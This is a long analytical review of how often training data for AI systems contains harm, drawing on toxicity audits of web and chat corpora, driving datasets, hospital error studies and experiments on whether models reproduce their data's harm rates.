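An earlier paper, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), also scored OpenWebText documents for toxicity. It used Perspective API, a commercial tool for moderating online comments. The tool estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that might drive people out of a discussion. The paper counted a document as toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

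| Detector | What makes a document toxic | C4 | OpenWebText |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word list (Elazar and colleagues) | Any listed term | 0.01% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4 Omni (Mendu and colleagues) | The page promotes or enables harm | 2.1% | – |
| Perspective API (Gehman and colleagues) | The document's score is 0.5 or more | – | 2.1% |
| Sentence classifier (Elazar and colleagues) | Any toxic sentence | 5.75% | 16.5% |

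Both detectors that classify whole documents flag about 2% of them, but the match is a coincidence because they were run on different collections and detect different things. Perspective API caught only 51% of the toxic pages among the 491 that the experts labelled. It mostly detects hate, sexual content and insults, so it can miss a calmly written guide to credit card fraud, which contains none of these.

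### Rates by source and language

Gehman and colleagues also scored WebText, the original collection that OpenWebText recreates and that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Its toxicity rate was 4.3%, twice that of OpenWebText, even though OpenAI had blocked links from some offensive communities. In a sample of 100,000 sentences from a collection of novels and other books, Perspective API rated 9.1% as toxic.

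*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) used the same tool on a mixture of 15 collections with 339 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), split into 2,000-token samples. Overall, 4.1% of the samples scored at least 0.5. The rate was 18% in the book collection BookCorpus2 and 11% in a set of story-like web pages. It was below 1% in Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, scientific papers, medical abstracts and GitHub code.

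The high rates for books probably reflect the detector's limitations more than novelists' toxicity. Gehman and colleagues give an example in which one character bellows insults at another. Perspective API scores the insults as if someone had posted them in a comment section. Whether such dialogue is harmful in an anchor depends on the model's use. A model that writes villains needs examples of it, but a model that answers customers should not imitate it.

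The low toxicity rate for GitHub doesn't reflect security flaws in the code, such as buffer overflows, because toxicity audits measure offensive language. Code can therefore rank among the cleanest parts of a mixed corpus in such an audit, however insecure it is.

Perspective API also makes systematic errors. Such tools overestimate toxicity in text that mentions a minority, including harmless sentences such as "I'm a gay man". Gehman and colleagues found that Perspective's scores rise with the likelihood that a text is in African American English. These errors inflate the measured toxicity rate for some groups of writers, and a filter using the same scores would remove more of their text.

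All these figures are for English. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) examines six snapshots of the Chinese part of Common Crawl and reports far higher rates of what it calls pollution. In 2026, pollution made up 79.5% of the Chinese part. Adult content alone made up 68.7%, compared with 55.9% in 2023 and 28.0% in 2024, so the rate varies widely between snapshots. These estimates come from the statistics of sampled tokens rather than from labelled pages, and pollution is a different category from toxicity, so the 79.5% can't be compared directly with the 4.1% for English. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the English rates hold for other languages.

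### Conversations and instructions

Developers usually take a model trained on raw web text, train it further on example conversations, and use the result as the reference policy for a chat assistant's KL penalty. So the harm rate in conversations matters more for these systems than the rate in Common Crawl.

Several collections of real conversations between people and chatbots exist, and researchers have run OpenAI's moderation tool on them. *WildChat* (2024) and *ShareChat* (2025) report the share of single messages that the tool flags:

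| Collection | User messages | Chatbot replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (a sample of 1,000 examples) | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| ShareChat | 2.9% | 3.2% |

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) reports that 5% of conversations contain at least one flagged message. The true rate is probably higher, because the flagging tool may have low recall.

These rates are close to those for web pages, but the content is different. In WildChat, 88.5% of the toxic user messages are sexual. Many are presumably requests for erotic stories. A company may not want its assistant to write these, but they are very different from requests for help with a crime.

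A later version of WildChat has a much higher rate. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), WildChat's makers removed 1.54 million toxic conversations and kept 3.20 million, so about 32% of the full collection had counted as toxic. Part of the increase must come from counting conversations instead of messages. Repetition may explain more of it. The same study then filtered the kept conversations for frequently repeated phrases, which removed three quarters of the English ones. If the toxic conversations were as repetitive, a few people (or scripts) sending the same request thousands of times could account for much of the 32%. A rate per user would settle this and might be far lower.

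The bigger problem with using these collections as an anchor is that people wrote only the user messages. An assistant learns to imitate the replies, which here come from other models. The reply figures therefore measure how often chatbots, with whatever safety training they had, produced flagged text for this mix of users. The mix matters because *ShareChat* reports that users who write more toxic messages get more toxic replies, on every platform where it tested this.

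Demonstrations in which people also wrote the replies are much rarer. Two well-known sets are Dolly, written by employees of the software company Databricks, and Open Assistant, written by volunteers. *WildChat* compares both with its own data, using the same moderation tool, and finds that their rates are lower, which puts them below 6.05% for instructions and 5.18% for replies. These limits are loose, and the real rates may well be much lower, since people who write model answers for a public dataset have little reason to be abusive. Their answers can still be wrong, however, and a moderation tool doesn't check for that.

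### Lies, bad advice and manipulation

A word list or Perspective API would not detect a false claim about a vaccine if it were politely worded. The closest category in the audit by Mendu and colleagues is ideology, which includes health disinformation. This category covers 0.2% to 0.6% of pages, and misinformation and bias together make up about 46% of it. But the detector misses over 40% of the toxic pages in this category, and ordinary errors and lies (a fake product review, a wrong dosage, an invented quotation) mostly fall outside it.

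Gehman and colleagues judged reliability by publisher, matching documents' web addresses with existing ratings of how factually reliable news sites are. Of the documents that appear in both OpenWebText and GPT-2's training data and come from a rated site, at least 12% come from sites of low or mixed reliability. That is three to six times the toxicity rates in the same two collections. This suggests that falsehood is more common than abuse in this kind of data, although the 12% isn't a rate of false statements, since unreliable sites also publish accurate articles and reliable ones make mistakes.

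*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers publish a standard "data safety report card" with every dataset. Half of the paper's own card shows how a sample of the data is distributed over safety scores from 0 to 5. The other half shows how often certain phrases occur per million tokens, in 14 categories that include defamation, elections and "specialized advice" on matters such as medicine, law and money.

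The phrase counts are a poor measure of harm. The self-harm list includes "suicide hotline", the hate list includes "hate speech", and the defamation list includes "defamation lawsuit", all phrases that people use mainly when they oppose the harm or report on it. The bad-advice list includes "unlicensed advice" and "unapproved therapy", but someone who recommends a useless cancer treatment is unlikely to call it an unapproved therapy. A high count could even mean that a corpus contains many warnings.

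The safety scores are more promising, because a language model reads the text before assigning a score and gives a reason for it. But the scores still depend on which model is used. Maini and colleagues compared several models' scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a 4 to an article about sunglasses with a motorised shade, because of a joke about a glowing ball in the sky that sends out radiation. Existing tools instead flagged too little. Of the texts that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher, Llama Guard, a model for detecting unsafe content, caught 10%, and a profanity checker caught 3%. The researchers settled on a combination of two models that catches 95% of such texts. That recall is measured against GPT-4o-mini's scores, so any harm that GPT-4o-mini overlooks doesn't count as a miss.

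Exposure of personal data is a harm outside the usual toxicity categories, and there is a usable estimate of it. Elazar and colleagues searched for phone numbers by their format and checked 100 matches by hand in most collections. They estimate that C4 contains 19.7 million phone numbers, about one for every 19 documents. Many will belong to shops and offices that want people to call, and the search doesn't separate these from private numbers.

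None of these audits has a category for everyday manipulation, such as flattery, false urgency or a sales pitch that leaves out the price. Adding one would be hard because auditors would have to know what was true, and often what the writer knew, to recognise a lie or a manipulative omission, whereas they can usually recognise an insult from the sentence alone.

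## How often do recorded human drivers and clinicians act unsafely?

About half of the drivers in one large set of recordings follow the car ahead too closely at some point, but American drivers have only about two police-reported crashes per million miles. Either following too closely or crashing could reasonably count as unsafe driving, so the harm rate of a driving anchor can vary by a factor of millions depending on the definition of harm. The range is smaller in hospital care. About a fifth of medication doses deviate from the doctor's order in some way, while about one hospital stay in 15 includes a preventable injury and one in 100 a serious one. Unlike code and text, driving and medicine have outside counts of the harm itself, such as police reports and reviews of patient charts.

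### Four datasets and one set of thresholds

Most driving data comes from cars fitted with cameras and laser scanners. Software turns the recordings into tracks, which give the positions of the recording car and each road user around it several times a second. In *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024) applied the same tests to four sets of tracks, three from sensors on cars (Lyft, nuPlan and Argoverse 2) and one from drones (DeepUrban). They cut the tracks into 11-second scenarios and measured the share of road users who crossed each threshold.

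The threshold closest to an actual accident is a time to collision below 2 seconds. Time to collision is how long it would take two road users to hit each other if they carried on as they are. To calculate it, the researchers moved both along the paths that they really took afterwards, but at their current speed and acceleration, and checked every half second whether they overlapped. Other studies use limits between 1.5 and 4 seconds. These are the results for the training part of each dataset (DeepUrban has only one part):

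| Threshold | Lyft | nuPlan | Argoverse 2 | DeepUrban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed above 14 m/s | 4.48% | 1.32% | 6.32% | 3.01% |
| Speeding up or braking at more than 6 m/s² | 9.57% | 1.32% | 11.66% | 0.00% |
| Time to collision below 2 seconds | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.42% | 0.00% |
| Crossing a solid line | 0.16% | 0.88% | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Under 1.5 m from a pedestrian at a crossing | 0.00% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.01% |
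| Under 1.5 m to the side of a cyclist | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.04% |

The validation data, which developers set aside to check their models, gives similar figures except in nuPlan, where the share above 14 m/s falls to 0.84% and the share crossing a solid line doubles to 1.76%. Rates are rounded, so 0.00% in nuPlan, with its 12.9 million tracked road users, could still mean about 640 close calls.

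The speed threshold is a weak proxy for speeding because the researchers applied the same one, 50 km/h, to every road. That is the usual limit in German towns and close to a common American one, but a driver doing 60 km/h where the limit is 70 counts as a violator, while one doing 45 km/h past a school with a limit of 30 doesn't. The rate therefore depends heavily on how many fast roads a dataset includes. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) found speeding in more than 10% of nuPlan's training scenes, although only 1.3% of the road users in the same dataset exceed 14 m/s. Some of that difference arises because the first figure counts scenes and the second counts road users.

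The acceleration figures are even less reliable. A change of 6 m/s² is close to emergency braking, and it is hard to believe that one road user in nine did something like that within 11 seconds. Sensor noise is a likelier explanation. The researchers calculated speed from the change in position between two frames, and acceleration from the change in speed. With frames a tenth of a second apart, an error of e metres in a single position produces a false acceleration of

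2e / (0.1)² = 200e.

A 3-centimetre error is therefore enough to reach the threshold. Some tracks in the Lyft data reach almost 100 m/s (360 km/h), which Kurenkov and colleagues also attribute to noise. The rate is lowest in the drone recordings, where the view from above is less obstructed. It is also fairly low in nuPlan, whose makers computed the tracks after recording, with software that could use later frames to correct earlier ones.

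The same noise may affect the time to collision, which is calculated from the current acceleration. A false acceleration of 6 m/s² would put a car's predicted position almost 7 metres too far forward after 1.5 seconds. Kurenkov and colleagues interpret the 0.42% in Argoverse 2 as a distinct pattern of driving, but Argoverse 2 also has the highest share of implausible accelerations. Noise can't fully explain the 0.42%, though, because Lyft has nearly as many implausible accelerations and only an eighth as many close calls.

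For cyclists, the marginal and conditional rates are far apart. In nuPlan and Argoverse 2, only about one road user in 10,000 came within 1.5 metres to the side of a cyclist, mainly because most drivers never met one. When a vehicle was near a cyclist, at least a quarter of the recorded sideways distances were below 1.5 metres in every dataset except Lyft. This conditional figure probably overstates the danger, because a car waiting behind a cyclist also has a small sideways distance.

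### The rules that drivers bend

A better measure of speeding uses the limit on each road. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) applied such a measure to the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds 574 hours of driving in six American cities. They matched each vehicle to the nearest lane on the map and divided that lane's speed limit by the vehicle's speed, so a driver at or below the limit scores 1 and a driver at twice the limit scores 0.5. They then averaged each driver's scores over a scenario. More than 60% of drivers kept strictly to the limit, and the average score was 0.967. Scores below 0.75 were rare. A score of 0.75 means a speed one third above the limit, not 25% above it as the paper states.

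Up to 40% of drivers exceeded the limit, but that rate covers only vehicles driving at 80% of the limit or faster. The speed analysis excluded slower vehicles because most were parked or stuck in traffic, which left 4.4 million data points. An analysis of following distance in the same dataset excluded only vehicles slower than 5 km/h and covers 14.3 million. If all of the extra vehicles obeyed the limit, the share of speeding drivers would fall to about 12%.

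The study measured following distance against the three-second rule, an American recommendation to stay at least as far back as the car travels in three seconds. At 50 km/h, that is 42 metres. Just over half of the drivers kept to the rule throughout, which gave them a score of 1. Serious violations were less common, and almost 80% of drivers had an average score of at least 0.75, equivalent to a gap of 2.25 seconds if they were following someone the whole time. But drivers with nobody ahead of them also score 1, so compliance must be lower among those who were following another car. The lowest scores are partly due to errors, because the software sometimes detected two overlapping vehicles where there was one.

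Almost half of drivers follow too closely, but at most 0.4% come within two seconds of a collision. Both can be true because a car that follows another at the same speed, however closely, never catches up with it, so its time to collision is infinite. Tailgating is dangerous because the car in front might brake, though it usually doesn't.

Bogdoll and colleagues don't regard most of these violations as harm, because they consider slight rule-bending socially accepted and often necessary to keep traffic moving. They want automated cars to have data on how far people bend each rule. A designer who worries about collisions might accept an anchor that includes such behaviour, but a company that must certify that its cars obey the law might not.

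### Human scores on planning benchmarks

Benchmarks for driving software simulate and score the route that a planner chooses, and they usually score the recorded human route in the same way for comparison. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that human drivers score 100% for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision. The benchmark's scene selection guarantees all three results, so they are not evidence that human driving data is a nearly harmless anchor for AI systems.

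The overall score for a four-second scene is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12.

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying in the drivable area, TTC for time to collision, EP for progress along the route and C for comfort. Each lies between 0 and 1. In an at-fault collision, the score is 0 if the human hit another road user and at most 0.5 if they hit a fixed object. Leaving the drivable area also gives a score of 0. If the human came too close to a collision, TTC is 0 and the score can't exceed 7/12, or about 0.58. The benchmark excludes every scene in which the human scored below 0.8, so it contains none with any of these problems.

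The filtering had good reasons behind it. It was meant to ensure that every scene had an acceptable solution and to remove scenes in which the software had drawn a vehicle's outline in the wrong place. The human score was 91% before the filtering and 94.8% after it. The remaining shortfall comes entirely from humans making slower progress than the planner that sets the standard. If slow progress lowered the human score by the same amount in the unfiltered data, up to about 4% of the unfiltered scenes would have a score of zero. This rough figure is not a harm rate, because the score doesn't separate unsafe driving from misplaced outlines.

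The second version of the benchmark is lenient in a different way, because it doesn't penalize a planner for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke (*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, 2026). According to *PlanWAM* (2026), this exemption covers every part of the score, including new parts for obeying traffic lights and driving in the right direction. A planner that copies a human running a red light therefore loses no points for it. The exemption makes sense if most recorded violations are labelling errors, but it also hides real violations.

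The nuPlan benchmark doesn't select scenes by the human score, but its human collision figures are mostly artefacts. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, replayed human routes in 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each:

| Other traffic in the simulation | Human collision score | Human overall score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves as it did in the recording | 98.8 | 93.5 |
| Reacts according to a simple rule | 85.6 | 80.3 |

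The human routes are identical in both rows. In the second, simulated drivers follow the centre of their lanes and adjust their speed to the car ahead, but the replayed human can't respond to them. Most of the additional collisions therefore come from the simulation. Even 98.8 is far too low to be realistic, because it implies at-fault collisions in at least 1.2% of the scenarios, or about three per hour of driving. The simulated car follows the human route only approximately, and small errors in position can turn a narrow pass into a collision.

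*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports the same overall scores, rounded. Its rule-based planner scores 92 in reactive traffic, well above the human 80, but this doesn't show that the planner drives more safely than people. On a harder set of nuPlan scenarios, Tang and colleagues report human scores of 86 with replayed traffic and 69 with reactive traffic. People may well drive worse in difficult situations, but the simulation is also less accurate in them.

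### Crashes

Police reports give a much better estimate of how often people crash. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides about 6.7 million police-reported crashes a year in the United States by 3.2 trillion miles of driving, which gives 2.1 crashes per million miles. The death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014.

City streets have higher crash rates. The robotaxi company Waymo compares its cars with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver and had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury, a reduction of 95%. This implies that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. For crashes in which an airbag inflates, the same calculation gives 1.6 per million miles. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury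 crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 707 fewer crashes with any injury, a reduction of 82%, which implies a human rate of 3.9 per million miles.

The human benchmark rate for injury crashes alone is almost twice the national rate for all police-reported crashes, but the two rates are measured differently. Waymo notes that the benchmark covers only surface streets, while the national rate includes motorways, where people drive many miles between crashes. The national rate also counts a crash between two cars once, although two drivers were in it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* describes how researchers built such benchmarks from police reports and state mileage data, matched to the vehicle types, road types and locations of Waymo's cars.

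Minor collisions are even more common. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) finds 14 to 64 crashes per million miles across several human-driven and automated fleets in San Francisco. Fleet operators probably report many small bumps that ordinary drivers would not report to the police.

To compare crashes with the violations in driving datasets, they need a common unit. At the median speed in nuPlan (7.4 m/s), a vehicle covers 81 metres in 11 seconds, or a twentieth of a mile. The rates then look roughly like this:

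| Event | How often in 11 seconds of driving |
| --- | --- |
| Crossing a solid line | 1 in 57 to 1 in 2,500 |
| Time to collision below 2 seconds | 1 in 240 to fewer than 1 in 20,000 |
| Police-reported crash | 1 in 9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury (city streets) | 1 in 90 million |
| Death | 1 in 1.5 billion |

At Lyft's rate of 0.05%, there are nearly 5,000 close calls for every police-reported crash. At Argoverse 2's rate, there are about 40,000. These ratios are uncertain because some of the close calls are noise, but even if they were ten times too high, there would still be hundreds of close calls per crash. The same driving anchor can therefore have a harm rate of 1% or one in ten million, depending on whether close calls count as harm or only crashes do.

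The table also shows why driving logs are too short to measure crash rates. The recording cars in nuPlan drove perhaps 21,000 miles in 1,282 hours. At the national rate, the expected number of crashes over that distance is 0.04, so there is about a 96% chance of seeing none. Zero crashes would also be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to 142 per million miles, almost 70 times the national average. Recording ten crashes would take about 290,000 hours of ordinary driving.

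Including the other tracked vehicles helps, but the data is still too limited to measure a crash rate. Even if all 12.9 million road users in nuPlan's training data were drivers and stayed in view for the full 11 seconds, they would have covered about 650,000 miles, enough for one or two expected crashes. Serious crashes are even harder to measure. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven by the company's software with trained operators on board. That was enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rates of the two mildest classes of collision, which are far more frequent than the severe ones.

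Developers who have only logs therefore tend to count close calls instead of crashes. This works only if the ratio of close calls to crashes stays the same. For human drivers, that ratio depends partly on how well they brake or swerve at the last moment. A system that copied their habit of driving too close but not their reactions would crash more often than human drivers with the same number of close calls.

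### Who was driving?

Company vehicle operators, rather than ordinary members of the public, drove the recording cars in nuPlan, with instructions to drive naturally and safely (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*). They followed known routes, such as the roads between hotels and casinos in Las Vegas. The dataset leaves out night driving and heavy rain because these would have made the tracks less accurate. These conditions should make the recorded driving safer than average, though the operators evidently still sped.

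In most other datasets, including Lyft, Waymo and the two versions of Argoverse, the recording car was sometimes under automated control. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that a planner trained on such data may imitate less desirable behaviour. A system anchored to this seemingly human data is also partly anchored to an earlier machine's driving. The same is true of code that programmers wrote with an AI assistant.

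Nearly all of the millions of tracks that Kurenkov and Bogdoll and their colleagues counted belong to road users around the recording car, who are mostly ordinary people. The violation rates therefore mainly describe the public, while the benchmark scores describe the recording car's operators. Which of the two matters depends on whom the model imitates. A planner trained only on the recording car's route is anchored to the operators. Tang and colleagues train their model to predict the next movement of every road user in the scene, so it is anchored to the public as well.

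Datasets made by careful drivers also contain few examples of dangerous driving. For *Towards Defensive Autonomous Driving* (2021), Oh, Lee and colleagues staged their own examples on a test track in South Korea because they judged that existing datasets had too few. They acted out 369 dangerous situations, including near-collisions and reckless overtaking, but left out the riskiest ones for safety. Dangerous driving makes up about a third of the frames in their dataset. The researchers chose that share, so it doesn't indicate how common such driving is, but a model that learned to imitate the whole dataset would still be anchored partly to dangerous driving.

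### Treatment decisions in hospitals

Hospital records are another kind of demonstration data. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used them to train a system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Such records show what the doctors gave and whether the patient survived, but not whether the decision was a mistake. Deaths are a poor measure of mistakes, because doctors give the most aggressive treatment to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die whatever treatment they get.

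Researchers who want a rate of harm therefore have clinicians read through patients' charts and look for adverse events, which are injuries caused by the care and not by the illness. Bates, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care*, did this for a random sample of 2,809 admissions to 11 hospitals in Massachusetts in 2018. They found at least one adverse event in 23.6% of the admissions. The reviewers judged 222 of the 978 events, or 22.7%, to be preventable. The rates per admission were:

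| What happened during the stay | Share of admissions |
| --- | --- |
| Any adverse event | 23.6% |
| A preventable adverse event | 6.8% |
| A preventable adverse event that was at least serious | 1.0% |

Preventable events matter most when human decisions anchor an AI system. If a patient has an allergic reaction to a drug and nobody could have known about the allergy, the doctor's decision was still a good one to imitate.

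An older and larger study, *Incidence of adverse events and negligence in hospitalized patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991), reviewed 30,121 records from hospitals in New York State in 1984 and found adverse events in 3.7% of admissions. The newer study's rate is about six times as high, but the two aren't directly comparable. The older study counted only injuries that prolonged the stay or left the patient with a disability at discharge, whereas the newer one included milder injuries. Reviewers in the older study attributed 27.6% of the events to negligence, equivalent to 1.0% of admissions. The newer study found the same rate of serious preventable events, although negligence and preventability are different standards.

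Each admission may also include hundreds of treatment decisions, while a treatment policy chooses one action at a time. If a stay involved 200 decisions (an invented figure) and mistakes were independent, a rate of 6.8% per admission would correspond to about 0.035% per decision.

Direct observation gives a much higher rate per action. *Medication errors observed in 36 health care facilities* (Barker, Flynn and colleagues, 2002) compared the doses patients received with what the doctors had ordered. Of 3,216 doses, 605 (19%) were wrong in some way. Of these errors, 43% were only in timing. The researchers judged 7% of the errors to be potentially harmful, or about 1.3% of all doses.

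Many of these errors would not appear in the training data. A nurse who gives the wrong dose without noticing will record the right one, so a policy trained on the chart will learn the right dose. A prescribing error, however, puts the wrong dose on the chart. The harm rate of a clinical anchor could therefore be lower than the rate of harm to patients for some kinds of mistake and close to it for others. Chart reviews also miss mistakes that left no trace in the notes, so even a careful review probably underestimates how many wrong decisions a policy would learn.

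### Robot and computer-use demonstrations

Robot and computer-use demonstrations have no established harm rate comparable to crash statistics or chart reviews. Developers collect these demonstrations by having people steer robot arms or carry out tasks on websites, and they often record whether each attempt succeeded. Success is a poor measure of harm, because someone who steers a robot to put a cup in the dishwasher may crack a plate and still complete the task. Someone who books the right flight may also agree to share the customer's data with advertisers.

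To measure a harm rate, reviewers would have to define harm, for instance as any contact above a certain force, or any purchase, deletion or message the user hadn't asked for. They would also have to check recordings for it, including those of failed attempts, which may contain more harm than the successful ones. The rate would depend on who gave the demonstrations, as it does for driving. A paid operator who moves plastic cups around a laboratory has little opportunity to hurt anyone, so a low rate there would be weak evidence about how people behave in a kitchen with a child in it.

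## Does a model trained on human data do harm at the same rate as the data?

A model does harm at roughly the same rate as its training data if it gets the same mix of requests that people were responding to in the data. In the most direct test, a scanner flagged 5.0% of the functions in a training set and 5.9% of the functions the trained model wrote. But users rarely send the same mix, and when prompts are chosen to provoke harm, models produce it far more often than it appears in the data as a whole.

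### What a perfect imitator would do

A perfect imitator would respond to each situation exactly as the demonstrators did, so its harm rate in each kind of situation would equal the data's rate for that kind. Its overall harm rate could still be much higher or lower than the data's, depending on who uses it and for what, as in the earlier example of the assistant for web shops.

Whether a model does harm at the same rate as its data also depends on how developers choose its outputs. If 30% of programmers answer a request insecurely, a perfect imitator must sample at random from its predictions to do so 30% of the time. Some systems instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next piece of text. In the simplest case, where the only choice is between a secure and an insecure function call, greedy decoding turns a human rate of 30% into 0% and a human rate of 60% into 100%.

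### The most direct test

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, fine-tuned a small version of the code model DeepSeek-Coder on 4.4 million Python functions from public repositories. Each function came with its description and its signature, the line that names the function and its inputs. They then had the model write 551,641 more functions from descriptions that they had set aside at random, so the requests had the same mix as the training data. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the training functions and 5.85% of the model's. (The flags include general quality issues, though 582 of the 686 rules concern security.)

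The researchers also trained a second copy of the model after removing every function that Semgrep had flagged or couldn't parse from the fine-tuning data. Semgrep flagged only 2.16% of the functions this copy wrote, so the first copy probably learned most of its flawed patterns from the fine-tuning data. The rest could come from code in DeepSeek-Coder's original training data, or from the model's own mistakes.

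Syntax errors were much more common in the model's code than in its training data. They appeared in 0.8% of the training functions but 7.1% of the model's. A copy trained without the broken functions still made them in 6.7% of its functions, so almost all of the errors came from something other than copying broken code. This suggests that a weak model copies people's bad habits at about the human rate but also makes errors, through lack of skill, that people rarely make. The model had only 1.3 billion parameters, and a stronger one would presumably make fewer of these errors.

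### Continuing a toxic text

Mendu and colleagues tested prompts that are themselves close to harm. They took 10,376 snippets from web pages, cut each one where the continuation seemed most likely to be toxic, and had six base language models continue the opening. Base models have learned to predict text but haven't been trained further as assistants, so they are fairly close to pure imitators.

GPT-4 Omni labelled 26.7% of the models' continuations toxic. The rate was 76% after openings that were already toxic, 12.3% after the others, and 9.6% after openings on harmless subjects. These figures imply that about 23% of the openings were toxic. If half had been toxic, the overall rate for the same models would have been 44%, so the 26.7% depends on the choice of openings as much as on the models. Results were similar for all six models, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

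All these rates are far above the 2% to 4% of web pages that Mendu and colleagues labelled toxic, but that doesn't show the models are worse than the people they imitate. The people who wrote the snippets may have continued just as badly, and the paper gives no toxicity rate for what they wrote next. The 76% is also probably too high, because the detector judged the opening and the continuation together, so a toxic opening followed by a harmless sentence could still count as toxic. The lower rates avoid this problem, but the models used greedy decoding, which could have raised or lowered any of the figures.

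### Changing the share of harmful data

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator on several datasets that differed in their share of unsafe images. The original collection held 7.9 million captioned images. A detector called LlavaGuard, which looks for nudity, violence, weapons and six other categories, labelled 1.2% of them unsafe. The researchers removed these images for one dataset and duplicated them for two others. They then gave each trained generator 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones meant to elicit unsafe images, and ran LlavaGuard on the results:

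| Unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

The paper describes 20.6% unsafe outputs from a model trained on 1.2% unsafe images as a 17-fold amplification. That is misleading, because it compares the rate across all training images with the rate on a test that consists mostly of adversarial prompts. The same generator's rate was 0.9% on safe prompts, slightly below the data's, and 22.8% on adversarial prompts. If one prompt in a hundred were adversarial, its overall rate would be about 1.1%. Showing amplification would require comparing the 22.8% with the share of unsafe images among training images with similar captions, which could well be higher.

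On safe prompts, the training data made no measurable difference. But each rate is based on only 5 to 12 flagged images, some of them probably false alarms, so the test could easily have missed a small effect.

On adversarial prompts, more unsafe training data led to more unsafe outputs, but not in proportion. Raising the unsafe share of the training data from zero to 1.2% increased the rate of unsafe outputs by 4.5 percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% increased the rate by only one point. The added unsafe outputs also had a different mix of harms from the training data. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original collection but accounted for only 0.8 of the roughly 4 points that those images added to the overall rate of unsafe outputs. Nudity made up 27.9% of the images and accounted for 1.8 points.

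The share of unsafe images in the training data seems to matter much more than their number. A model trained on a random million images, 1.2% of them unsafe, produced unsafe outputs 21.5% of the time. That is about the same rate as a model trained on the full collection, which had the same share but eight times as many unsafe images. When the million images included all 96,000 unsafe ones from the full collection, the share rose to 9.6% and the rate of unsafe outputs to 26.2%.

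Every generator trained for the same number of steps, so those with a higher share of unsafe images in their data also saw such images more often. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained another generator on data with 0.6% unsafe images and then doubled its training time. Its rate hardly changed (18.4% before, 18.8% after), whereas doubling the share to 1.2% added 1.6 points. This was a single run, and the pattern did not hold for a set of only 100,000 images, which gave 23.5% at a share of 1.2%. Still, the result is a good reason to describe an anchor by its harm rate rather than by its number of harmful items.

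### Harm that was never in the data

The generator trained without any images flagged by LlavaGuard still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. LlavaGuard might have missed some unsafe training images, so Friedrich and colleagues also removed every image that any of four detectors flagged, almost 15% of the remaining pool. The rate was still 13.6%. This small drop could be partly chance, because the first generator's rate ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% when they repeated the training and image generation with other random seeds.

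Their explanation is that the generator combines harmless things into harmful pictures. For instance, a model that has learned what people, knives and red liquid look like may be able to draw a stabbing without having seen one. The same ability to generalise lets it draw a harmless scene that nobody has photographed.

Further training can raise a model's harm rate even when detectors find no harm in the new data. When the researchers fine-tuned the 0% generator on about 3,000 high-quality images, all of which the four detectors had labelled safe, its rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suspect that the generator became better at drawing whatever the prompt asked for. This matters for anchors because the reference policy is usually a fine-tuned model.

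The experiment is limited as evidence about human data because other image generators had made nearly all of the training images, and every run used the same architecture. The researchers also trained one generator on 1.5 million real images from the web, after removing the flagged ones, and it produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time. Some harm therefore remains after filtering real images too, but they didn't test how the rate changes with the share of unsafe images in real data. The absolute rates also depend on the detector. For the generator trained on 0% unsafe images, the rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four detectors, although with every detector it was higher for the generators trained on 1.2% and 5%.

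### When the model knows less than the people did

People often act on information that the data leaves out. A programmer knows which program will call a function, and a doctor can see how ill a patient looks. An imitator without this information can at best copy people's average behaviour across cases it can't tell apart, and the average may be harmful even if people were careful in each case.

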